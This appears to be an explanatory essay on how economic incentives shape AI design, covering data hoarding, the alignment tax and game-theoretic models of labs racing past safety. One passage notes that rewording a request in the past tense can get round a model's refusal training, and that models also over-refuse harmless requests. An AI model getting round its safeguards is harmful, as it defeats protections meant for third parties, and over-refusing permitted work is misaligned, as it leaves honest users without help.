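# How economic incentives shape which AI systems get built: data dependence and safety constraints

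## What the question is and the ideas it needs

The design of an AI system consists of the choices that determine what it learns from, what it can do, how much it acts on its own and who may use it. Companies make most of these choices for the leading systems, and they have large costs to recover. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Profitability therefore affects what companies build. The open questions are how strongly it does so, through what mechanisms, and whether the result is worse for everyone else.

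Suppose a company plans to sell an office assistant and can build it in two ways. One version, the learning assistant, stores and trains on every conversation, and sends emails, books travel and pays invoices without asking. The other, the restricted assistant, deletes each conversation when it ends and waits for the user's approval before every action.

Many of the differences affect the company directly. Stored conversations give it training material that no competitor has, so next year's product will probably be better. It can also charge for the time customers save. But it pays for storage and security, for refunds after a wrong payment, and occasionally for a lawsuit. With the restricted assistant, the company gives up the data and the speed, though it may win a hospital or law firm that would never have bought the other one.

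Other effects do not enter the company's profit because they fall on people outside the transaction. Economists call such a cost or benefit an externality. Customers' emails mention colleagues, patients and relatives who never gave their consent. A supplier who gets a mistaken instruction loses an afternoon correcting it. If fraudsters find the assistant useful because it acts without asking, their victims are strangers to both seller and buyer.

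This can tip the choice. Suppose the learning assistant earns the company $10 more per customer each year but causes $15 of harm to outsiders, for which the company pays $3 in compensation. The company gains $7, but the company and outsiders together lose $5, leaving aside what customers gain.

Buyers face the same trade-off. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of a person who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The person believes that such AI systems are gradually disempowering humanity and doesn't want that to happen, but a single purchase adds very little to the problem and saves $9,900. If other people will hire the AI lawyer anyway, abstaining achieves even less. The example concerns extinction, but the same reasoning applies whenever one person gets the benefit and many people share the harm.

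Bengio and colleagues wrote the nearest thing to an official international statement on the matter. Governments commissioned their report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, but the writers had full discretion over its content, and it does not necessarily represent any government's view. They write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between what companies have reason to spend on reducing risk and what would be best for society. Their discussion gives reasons to expect this mismatch but does not measure it. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people depicted in sexual images generated without their consent. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset can face the same competitive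 pressure from each other. Liability law could shift some of the cost back to companies, but it is unclear how well it will do so when developers, application builders and users all contributed to the harm.

### Three separate claims

People arguing about incentives and AI design tend to conflate three claims. The data claim is that commercial reliance on large-scale data influences which systems developers build. The restriction claim is that restricting a system reduces its benefits. The selection claim is that markets and institutions favour designs with fewer constraints. The claims support one another when all are true, but any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

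An advertising business might train assistants on records of user behaviour because it already owns the records, and never try to build an assistant that works without them. The data claim would hold for this business. But the safety limits on its assistant might not make it any less useful, and customers might choose it as readily as any other product.

Suppose the cost claim is true, and an assistant that asks before paying an invoice is less useful than one that just pays it. If the law requires every seller to include the approval step, or if buyers would rather wait than risk a wrong payment, no seller gains customers by dropping it. Developers might also train the assistant on synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples, in which case the need for user data would not affect which systems they build.

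The selection claim can also hold on its own, though this is less obvious. Suppose two assistants serve their users equally well, but one went through months of costly safety work. Buyers cannot see the difference, so they choose the cheaper one. The constrained design loses even though the constraint did not make it worse for users, and data plays no part.

Keeping these claims separate matters for both interpreting evidence and choosing remedies. A lower test score after safety training supports the claim that constraints make systems perform worse, but it is little evidence of what the market will reward. If constraints don't make systems worse for users but constrained systems still lose in the market, better engineering of the constraints will not help much, whereas a rule that binds every seller might.

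### Four places for a constraint

A safety constraint is a deliberate limit on a system's training data, behaviour, autonomy or release, meant to prevent harm. A limit that a company imposes to sell a more expensive subscription does not count. Which of these things a constraint limits affects how much it costs and who pays.

A constraint on training data keeps a system from learning certain material. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which filtering the data stopped models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. Other examples are a promise not to train on customers' conversations and differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals almost nothing about any single record in its training data.

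Developers can instead leave the knowledge in the model and constrain its behaviour, usually by training it to refuse harmful requests. These constraints can fail in two ways. Some users get around them by rewording a request, and Bengio and colleagues report one line of work in which putting the request in the past tense was enough. The model may also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal and leaves honest users without help.

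Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person's approval. Constraints on autonomy include approval steps, spending caps and lists of tools the system may not use. They are needed because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage when a system acts alone. These constraints take up the user's attention, which is often what the user bought the system to save.

Finally, release concerns who gets the system and in what form. A company can keep a model on its own servers and watch how people use it, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output. Published weights cannot be recalled, and anyone who holds them can remove safeguards more easily. But publishing weights has positive externalities as well as negative ones. Open weights bring large benefits to researchers and to organisations with little money, and a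 company that withholds them denies those benefits to people who were never its customers.

One company rarely controls all four. A model provider trains a general model, and a downstream firm builds a product on it. The provider decides on the training data and the model's release, the downstream firm usually decides how much the product may do on its own, and both shape its behaviour. For the office assistant, deleting conversations constrains the training data, and asking for approval constrains autonomy. A seller could do either without the other, and has different incentives against each.

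### Data and the direction of invention

A data-intensive design is one whose quality depends on collecting large amounts of data, often about users. A data-saving design achieves its purpose with less, for instance by using synthetic data or built-in knowledge. Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), made the best-known case for data-intensive designs in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. In 2006, Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of errors, but it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, a standard collection that linguists had used for decades, and the researchers thought its size outweighed its flaws. They gave a similar example from photography, in which a program that fills gaps in pictures did poorly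 with thousands of photographs to draw on but quite well with millions.

Halevy and colleagues' explanation of which tasks succeed is a version of the data claim. They wrote that speech recognition and machine translation did well because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes and leave a huge record. Classifying documents or parsing sentences leaves no such record, so skilled people have to label the examples at great expense. The supply of data therefore helped determine which problems researchers solved, whether or not those were the problems that most needed solving.

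*Big Other* (Zuboff, 2015) addresses the commercial motive for collecting data. It uses the name "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order in which companies extract records of people's behaviour and create markets for predicting and modifying it. If that is right, a company has reason to collect more data than its product needs, because the data is valuable in itself. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) extends this concern to AI training. It describes considerable pressure on companies to build massive datasets to stay competitive, and privacy harms that add up across society in ways that individual rights over one's own data cannot fix. It also notes that some researchers were finding trade-offs between quality and quantity, so more data may not reliably produce better systems. The predictions that follow from King and Meinhardt's argument need testing.

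Economists call data non-rival because many people can use them at once without using them up. The company in the example can train its assistant, a spelling corrector and a fraud detector on the same conversations, and so could its competitors if they had a copy. Time a computer chip spends on one job, however, is unavailable for another. The theory of directed technical change holds that prices, market size and rules affect which kind of technology people invent, as well as how much of it. Halevy and colleagues describe Project Halo, an attempt to put a chemistry textbook into a form that a computer could reason with. Encoding the knowledge by hand cost $10,000 a page, while the web offered a trillion pages that were already written. Given that difference in cost, it is unsurprising that research went into learning from web text. Under this theory, if a law made data more expensive, we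 would expect more work on data-saving designs.

### The alignment tax

An aligned system is, roughly, one that acts as people want it to. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines it as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance, money or time given up to make a system safe rather than leave it unconstrained. In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" misleads people into thinking only of money. They also point out that nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax were zero.

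The forum post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An early version, Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, considered only time. Readers could vote on whether a careful project to build a very advanced AI would take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, than one that cut every corner. Christiano contributed partly by asking what people can do about the tax. EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises his answer: they can persuade developers to accept it or help them coordinate to do so, or they can do research that makes it smaller.

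The most useful breakdown is Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written around the turn of 2022 to 2023, when he led safety work at OpenAI. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. It can be measured as the difference between the two models' scores on a task, but Leike preferred to measure it as the extra computing power the aligned model needs, when used, to match the unaligned model's score. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike put the tax at 40%, but by his definition it is 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.

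Development taxes are the researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback that alignment work requires. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, they came to 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that did not depend on the size of the model, so the share could fall as models grew. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to sell. For GPT-3 it was about nine months, and by the time Leike wrote, the team could do the same work in three. He did not expect the shorter delay to last, since more capable models would at some point need new methods.

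The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers at that time preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, because raw models are not trained to help. The term is ambiguous because alignment work includes teaching a model to be useful, which sells, and teaching it to refuse, which may not. Experiments that measure the tax do not always separate the two. Leike noted that the preference for InstructGPT left out content restrictions, which the cost claim is mainly about.

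Leike moved from the cost claim to the selection claim. If several companies have equally capable models and one model has a performance tax, customers who care about the affected task will go elsewhere. Because switching is easy, he thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. Researchers have used formal models of technology races to work out when such pressure prevails and when it does not. Leike added that even a company without competitors would dislike the tax, because a weaker product is worth less to its customers and each month of delay means lost sales. His one example from the market was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more conservative limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He called this only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways.

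### Kinds of evidence

That example, like much of the evidence on AI companies, is limited because outsiders see what a company sold and how it fared, but rarely the design it rejected. Bengio and colleagues add that companies keep private much of what they know about training data and internal tests, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in use. Researchers can get around some of these problems with a natural experiment, an event such as a new law that changes conditions for some firms and not others, which lets them compare the two groups. Six kinds of evidence bear on the three claims, but none is enough for all three.

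| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Which conditions are enough to make firms collect too much data or spend too little on safety, and which changes reverse the result | Whether those conditions hold in the AI industry, or how large the effect is |
| Arguments about design | Whether a limit must remove some ability, or only happens to in present systems | How much anyone would miss the ability |
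| Experiments on models | What one constraint costs one model on a given test, with everything else held equal | Whether customers notice the loss, or whether newer models show it too |
| Experiments and surveys on people | What people choose, or say they would choose, among the options on offer | What they do over years with their own money, or what they would choose among products nobody has built |
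| Natural experiments | How real firms responded to a real change in law or in access to data | What a different change would do; other events at the same time can blur the result |
| The record of companies | What companies built, released, loosened or withdrew, and the reasons they gave | Whether those were the true reasons, or what the company would have done under other incentives |

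## Economic theory: why firms gather so much data and build systems that use it

Because data are non-rival, the company with the office assistant could share its stored conversations with competitors and still use them. Economic models help explain why it probably won't share them, why it can get them so cheaply, and how both could influence what it builds.

### Why firms use all their data and sell little of it

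*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) models an economy in which every sale produces one unit of data as a by-product. A firm's output is its labour multiplied by D^η, where D is the amount of data it uses and η measures how strongly output depends on data. The 2019 working-paper version sets η at 0.06, so doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4%. The data can come from the firm's own customers or from other firms. Tesla, for instance, could learn from trips by Waymo's and Uber's cars.

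Customers in Jones and Tonetti's model dislike having their data used. Firms that own the data ignore this, and each uses 100% of what its own customers generate. A planner who weighed privacy against output would use 56%. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that customers do not buy less from a firm that intrudes more on their privacy, although Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that it would be more natural if they did. The result therefore fits best where customers cannot see what a firm does with their data.

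Firms hoard data for a different reason. Selling it brings in revenue but also helps competitors displace the seller. In the numerical example, a firm that sold all its data could expect to last only about five years. Firms therefore sell 13% of their data, while the planner would again share 56%. Overall, people are as badly off as they would be under the planner with 7.5% less consumption. If customers own the data instead, they sell 49% and nearly all of this loss disappears. That remedy works only because the model rules out exclusive contracts. Otherwise, firms would pay customers not to sell to anyone else, and the hoarding would return.

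Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for a real economy. The firms in their model do not choose a design, since each sale automatically produces data. Still, hoarding probably affects design, because a company that cannot buy its competitors' data has to gather its own, and one way to do that is to build a product that records its users. Jones and Tonetti mention that Tesla collects data while its customers drive, and that Waymo instead set up artificial towns and drove its cars there.

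### When the feedback loop protects a leader

A firm can use data about its users to improve its product, and a better product attracts more users, who supply more data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) studies two versions of this loop. In across-user learning, a firm pools what it learns from everyone, as Google Maps does when it predicts traffic. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one customer. For example, a Nest thermostat learns a household's preferences, and the household would lose that customization if it switched brands.

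According to Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu thinks it is usually wrong to assume, as many executives do, that whoever starts first will stay ahead. Hagiu and Wright's model in the 2020 draft shows why. An incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in every period. Each product has a basic value plus an amount added by learning, which grows with past sales until it reaches a ceiling. A firm will sell below cost today if the data it gains will earn the money back later. The winner is the firm whose product would create more value over all future periods, with later periods counting for less.

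Suppose an incumbent and an entrant sell AI assistants that would be equally valuable without data. The incumbent has learned all it can, and its data add $40 a year to its assistant's value to a customer. The entrant's data add nothing in the first year, $20 in the second and $50 in every year after that. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the incumbent's learning is worth $400 in total and the entrant's $423. The entrant starts with no data but wins the market by selling at a loss until it catches up. If a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today, the totals are $200 and $176, and the incumbent keeps the market.

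Data therefore protect a leader when both firms learn at the same rate and the leader is further along, or when the leader's product can keep improving for longer. They protect it much less if learning soon levels off, or if the entrant can learn more from each record. The model leaves out the difficulty of financing years of losses, which in practice would favour the leader.

The incumbent also has an advantage when both assistants are free, because the entrant cannot undercut it on price. With across-user learning, customers then pick whichever assistant is better today, so the incumbent wins even when the entrant would have created more value. If a free product learns from each user as well as across users, people also have a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose. Hagiu and Wright think this probably happens with Google's search engine, even though switching to Bing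 costs nothing.

Forcing the leader to share its data may not help customers. In the model, an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to offer low prices now, and under some conditions customers lose more from the higher prices than they later gain.

The restricted assistant, which deletes every conversation, learns nothing from its users. To beat the incumbent in the example, it would need a basic value at least $40 a year higher, perhaps because hospitals will pay for confidentiality. Firms therefore have a reason to build the learning assistant even if the loop never produces a monopoly, because an entrant needs the data as much as a leader does.

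### When one person's data reveal another's

Data about one person also help a company to predict others, including people who aren't its customers, because people resemble their relatives, colleagues and neighbours. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this lowers the price of data.

Their opening example has one platform and two users whose characteristics are almost perfectly correlated. The steps are easier to follow with a correlation of 0.9. In this version, the users are Ana and Ben, and each person's data reveal everything about that person. The platform would pay up to $100 to know everything about either of them. Ana values her privacy at $50 and Ben values his at $300.

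If their data were unrelated, Ana would sell for $50 and Ben would refuse, which is the best outcome. With a correlation of 0.9, Ana's data also reveal 81% of the information about Ben (the square of 0.9, since the model measures information by the reduction in squared error). Once she has sold, Ben can protect only the remaining 19%, which he values at $57, so he accepts that price. His sale exposes Ana in the same way, so she accepts $9.50. The platform pays $66.50 for information that it values at $200. Ana and Ben lose privacy that they value at $350, so they and the platform are together $150 worse off than if nobody had sold anything.

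Ana and Ben would do better if they both refused to sell, and neither would then want to sell alone at these prices. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can bring about whichever stable outcome it prefers. This assumption is questionable with two users, but more plausible with millions who cannot coordinate.

The example shows that people may give away their data for very little even when they care about privacy, contrary to what some economists have inferred. Ben cares a great deal, but most of his privacy is already gone by the time he decides. Competition between platforms does not correct the price and can make matters worse. A tax set separately for each person would work but is impractical. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary remove from each person's data whatever reveals something about others.

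This is also a problem for Jones and Tonetti's remedy of customer ownership, because Ana and Ben own their data and still sell too much of it. Customer ownership comes close to the ideal in Jones and Tonetti's model partly because the model assumes that one person's data reveal nothing about anyone else. The two models are still compatible on how firms behave, since a company can collect too much data from people because the price is too low, and then share too little of it with other companies because it fears competition.

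Links between people can help them as well as harm them. *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2020) considers banks and insurers that use data about similar customers to judge each one. If the customers share a lasting trait, each person's participation benefits the others, because they need less effort to maintain a good reputation. Participation harms the others if the customers share only a passing circumstance, such as roadworks on the same route to work. The size and sign of the externality therefore depend on the type of data and how a company uses it. The privacy loss in Acemoglu and colleagues' model seems a closer fit for an assistant that reads emails about patients and relatives.

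### Diminishing returns and the search for new data

If data are so cheap, a company might be expected to collect more of the same kind indefinitely. But each addition helps less than the one before. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's errors to its size and its training data. A widely used one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The last term, B/D^β, is the part of the loss that more data can remove.

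In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 400 language models and estimated β at 0.28, which means that ten times the data cuts the data term to about 52% of its previous size. This estimate, known as the Chinchilla fit after a model they trained using their results, is now mainly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and repeated the calculation. They got a β of 0.3658, at which ten times the data cuts the term to about 43%. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their software had stopped searching for the best fit too early.

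Under the revised formula, going from 100 billion to one trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.11. Going from one trillion to ten trillion takes ten times as much additional text but lowers the loss by only 0.05.

More recent papers have found problems with the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that it fits the Chinchilla data better if β varies with model size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula fits those data well but predicts larger training runs poorly. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trace some of the error to the assumption that model size and data affect the loss independently. In their measurements, increasing both together reduces the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. To allow for this, they raise the sum of the two terms to a further power,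 which cut the average prediction error on the largest runs in their own experiments from 5.2% to 0.7%. Even with this correction, each extra token helps less than the last, at a rate that implies an exponent of roughly 0.3.

The exponent also depends on the kind of data. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the same formula to models of particle physics and gets a β of about 0.06, so ten times the data reduces the term to 0.87 of its previous value. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of sales forecasts at Amazon, which found that forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of data on that product but hardly improved with more products in its category.

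These results help explain why a company that already has most of the useful web text would look for other kinds of data. Another trillion tokens of similar text would improve its model only slightly. But web text contains few records of someone correcting an assistant's draft or an accountant working through messy books, so each new example of these tasks can improve the model more. Hagiu and Wright's economic model allows for this with an S-shaped learning curve, in which a small amount of data is of little use, then improvement is rapid, and then it levels off. A company with plenty of web text is on the flat upper part of one curve but may be near the steep part of the curves for several other tasks.

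The company can pay experts to produce such examples, or it can get them by recording how customers use the product. Recording is likely to be cheaper per example, especially if customers accept too low a price for their data. That favours the learning assistant, but the scaling laws do not prove it. They measure how well a model predicts text, and a small fall in loss could matter a great deal to customers or not at all. The fits described here also do not measure the returns to records of use.

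### Which methods researchers invent

The theory of directed technical change links the price of data to which methods researchers choose to improve. Suppose they can improve either methods that learn from data or methods that rely on knowledge people enter by hand. Plentiful data has two opposing effects. It enlarges the market for methods that use data, because they have more to work on. But it also lowers the value of what each unit of data produces, which raises the return to economising on the scarcer input, hand-entered knowledge.

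In the standard version of the theory, the relative reward for improving data-using methods is proportional to (D/H)^((σ−1)/σ), where D is the supply of data, H is the supply of hand-entered knowledge, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 2 and data become 100 times more plentiful relative to hand-entered knowledge, the relative reward rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the same change reduces the reward to a hundredth of its previous level, and researchers work on using the scarce hand-entered knowledge more efficiently.

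For much of what AI systems need to know, web text could probably replace the hand-entered knowledge of projects like Halo. That would put σ above 1, so the theory predicts the move towards methods that learn from data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found a similar response among Chinese facial-recognition firms, which produced more commercial software after winning government contracts that came with a lot of data.

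Together, the theory and the example of Ana and Ben imply that if data costs companies less than it costs society, companies will collect too much of it and researchers will put too much effort into methods that need it. Those methods then improve while data-saving ones do not, so the next company choosing between them has even more reason to pick the data-intensive design. Raising the price of data later would not immediately undo this, because researchers would still have to invent the alternatives.

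On an opposing view, AI systems are now limited less by proprietary data, which one company holds and others cannot get, than by computing power, talent and synthetic data. If so, the arguments above matter less. The scaling laws give this view some support. The computing needed for training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a company with ten times the text but no more chips could not train the same model on all of it. For a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens for each, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula implies that limited size and limited data each add about 0.08 to the loss, so a larger model would help about as much as more text. Talent also matters because a team with better methods learns more from each record, which is how the entrant in Hagiu and Wright's model can overtake a leader with more data. Jones and Tonetti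 themselves guess that data account for no more than 5% of the economy's output.

But a small contribution can decide which company wins. Any company with enough money can buy chips and hire researchers, but it usually cannot buy a competitor's usage records. If several companies have similar chips and staff, those records may distinguish their products.

Synthetic data pose a more serious challenge because they could replace user records. They are probably most useful where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and less useful for learning what a particular customer wanted. In the theory, their effect again depends on σ, this time between synthetic data and records of use. If synthetic data can easily replace those records, even a modest rise in the cost of user data would turn developers towards data-saving designs. Otherwise, developers would mostly pay the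 higher cost and keep recording.

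## Economic theory: when competition rewards speed and when it rewards safety

Competition affects how carefully companies build AI systems, as well as how much data they collect. An illustrative game with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose two labs are competing to release a new kind of AI system, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each lab chooses to be either Careful, testing thoroughly before release, or Fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one lab is Fast, it wins with probability 0.8. The winner's system then causes an accident with probability 0.05 if the winner was Careful and 0.25 if it was Fast. An accident destroys the prize and costs each lab 20, whichever lab caused it.

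If both labs are Careful, each has a 47.5% chance of keeping the prize (half of 95%) and a 5% chance of losing 20, so its expected payoff is 47.5 − 1 = 46.5. The same calculation gives the other payoffs.

| A lab's own choice | Its payoff if the other lab is Careful | Its payoff if the other lab is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 46.5 | 14.8 |
| Fast | 55.8 | 32.5 |

Each lab gets a higher payoff from choosing Fast, whatever the other lab does. Both therefore choose Fast and get 32.5 each, although they would get 46.5 each if both chose Careful.

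Larger losses from an accident change this. If each lab would lose more than about 78, neither gains by switching when both are Careful. But when both are Fast, neither gains by switching until the loss exceeds about 462. Between those figures, each lab does best by matching the other's choice, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The theory doesn't determine those expectations, but researchers have run a similar race game with people in laboratory experiments.

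The two thresholds are far apart because one lab's caution reduces the risk of an accident much less when the other lab is Fast. Switching from Careful to Fast raises the chance of an accident from 5% to 21% if the other lab is Careful. But if the other lab is Fast, switching to Careful lowers the chance only from 25% to 21%, because the Fast lab will probably win anyway.

Harm to outsiders is an externality, so it has no effect on either lab's choice. The choice does depend on how much speed helps a lab win. If the only lab to choose Fast won with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, each lab would do better by choosing Careful whatever the other lab did, even with the original accident cost of 20.

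### What makes a race dangerous

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1 and has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s wins, then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much teams care about who wins. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind if a competitor succeeds, and at 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

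Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount increases its chance of winning by 1/μ times that amount, and winning instead of a competitor is worth s × e to it. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the one case in n, with n teams, where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity brings two teams to full safety and lowers the risk with five teams to 60%. A higher μ also helps, because skill then counts for more than risk-taking, much as Careful became the better choice in the first game when speed gave less of an advantage.

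Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can pace themselves, with the leader pausing until either safety research or its competitor catches up. If one firm speeds up, the other sees this and responds, so cheating brings only a short lead.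 But if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, a cheater can build a larger lead before the other firm reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

The difference comes from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning about a competitor only affects how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so the threat of racing later can discourage racing now. AI companies revise their plans often, so the second assumption seems more realistic, provided they can see what their competitors are doing.

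Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern as in the first game. The firms race when risk is low, pace themselves when it is high, and may do either in between. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms developed at full speed, and safety research can keep up with 40% of that speed. Pacing then gives up 6 percentage points of growth, so by their formula, two firms that start level with safety research are better off pacing together if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 6% a year. They might still race, because each is tempted to get ahead. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but in one version of the model, racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

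*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe shared by all competitors deters none of them, because the loss cancels out when a competitor compares its options. This would be exactly true in the first game if the probability of an accident were the same whatever the labs did. The loss nearly cancels out when the other lab is Fast, because a lab's own choice then changes the probability by only 4 percentage points, but it matters much more when the other lab is Careful.

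### More competitors, and races nobody wants to win

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

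They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The first game shows how this can be rational. Suppose each lab loses 400 if there is an accident. A Fast lab that wins has a 75% chance of gaining 100 and a 25% chance of losing 400, so it loses 25 on average. If it lets a Fast competitor win, it loses 100 on average, because it still suffers from any accident but has no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a UChicago Harris article (2026), saying that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

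This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while investing billions in development. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may support regulation for their own benefit, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to give up safety. So a company's request for regulation is weak evidence that it would act cautiously without regulation.

The critical market size also affects what a limit on computing power would do. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work, so limiting computing power could increase the risk. When there are many firms, extra resources can make AGI less safe, so a limit could reduce the risk.

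Economists do not agree that more competitors always make a race more dangerous. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), which begins with the American and German nuclear projects of the Second World War, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes each competitor less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

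### How much faster do labs go when they race?

Those models show the direction of an incentive's effect but give little idea of its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to calculate that size for three labs. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model starts when AI systems can automate AI engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stood to gain.

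Racing labs get through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

Gan explains the gap by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a lab will accept it. Risk here means cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period. Under a common rule, labs that delay a month lose only the interest on their future gains, which Gan sets at 0.25%, so they accept the delay if it lowers the hazard by more than that. A lab acting alone bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75%. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize. Gan assumes that a one-year lead raises a lab's chance of beating two level competitors from one in three to 55%. The possible loss of the prize adds 7.5 percentage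 points to the reduction the lab needs, so a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by about 8.3%.

Gan removes the causes one at a time to see how much each matters. The 37-month figure in the table follows from Gan's formula for how research spending affects speed.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
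|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but bear all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Being early does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If labs already bear all the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the contest and the externality make each other worse. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard is more willing to take risks for the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

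These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then made the contest strong enough for that to be their best choice. The importance of the contest therefore follows partly from the assumption that labs race so hard. If the period takes less than about 13 months at full speed, or the probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes labs choose to spend half. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of that probability are 5 to 10%, though it should be higher if development goes at full speed.

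The model's result of 69 months would not necessarily be best for society, because the common rule counts only the labs' own gains and losses. It leaves out people who would benefit from better AI sooner and people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm. A rule that allowed a delay of at most 12 months would lower the risk only to 47%.

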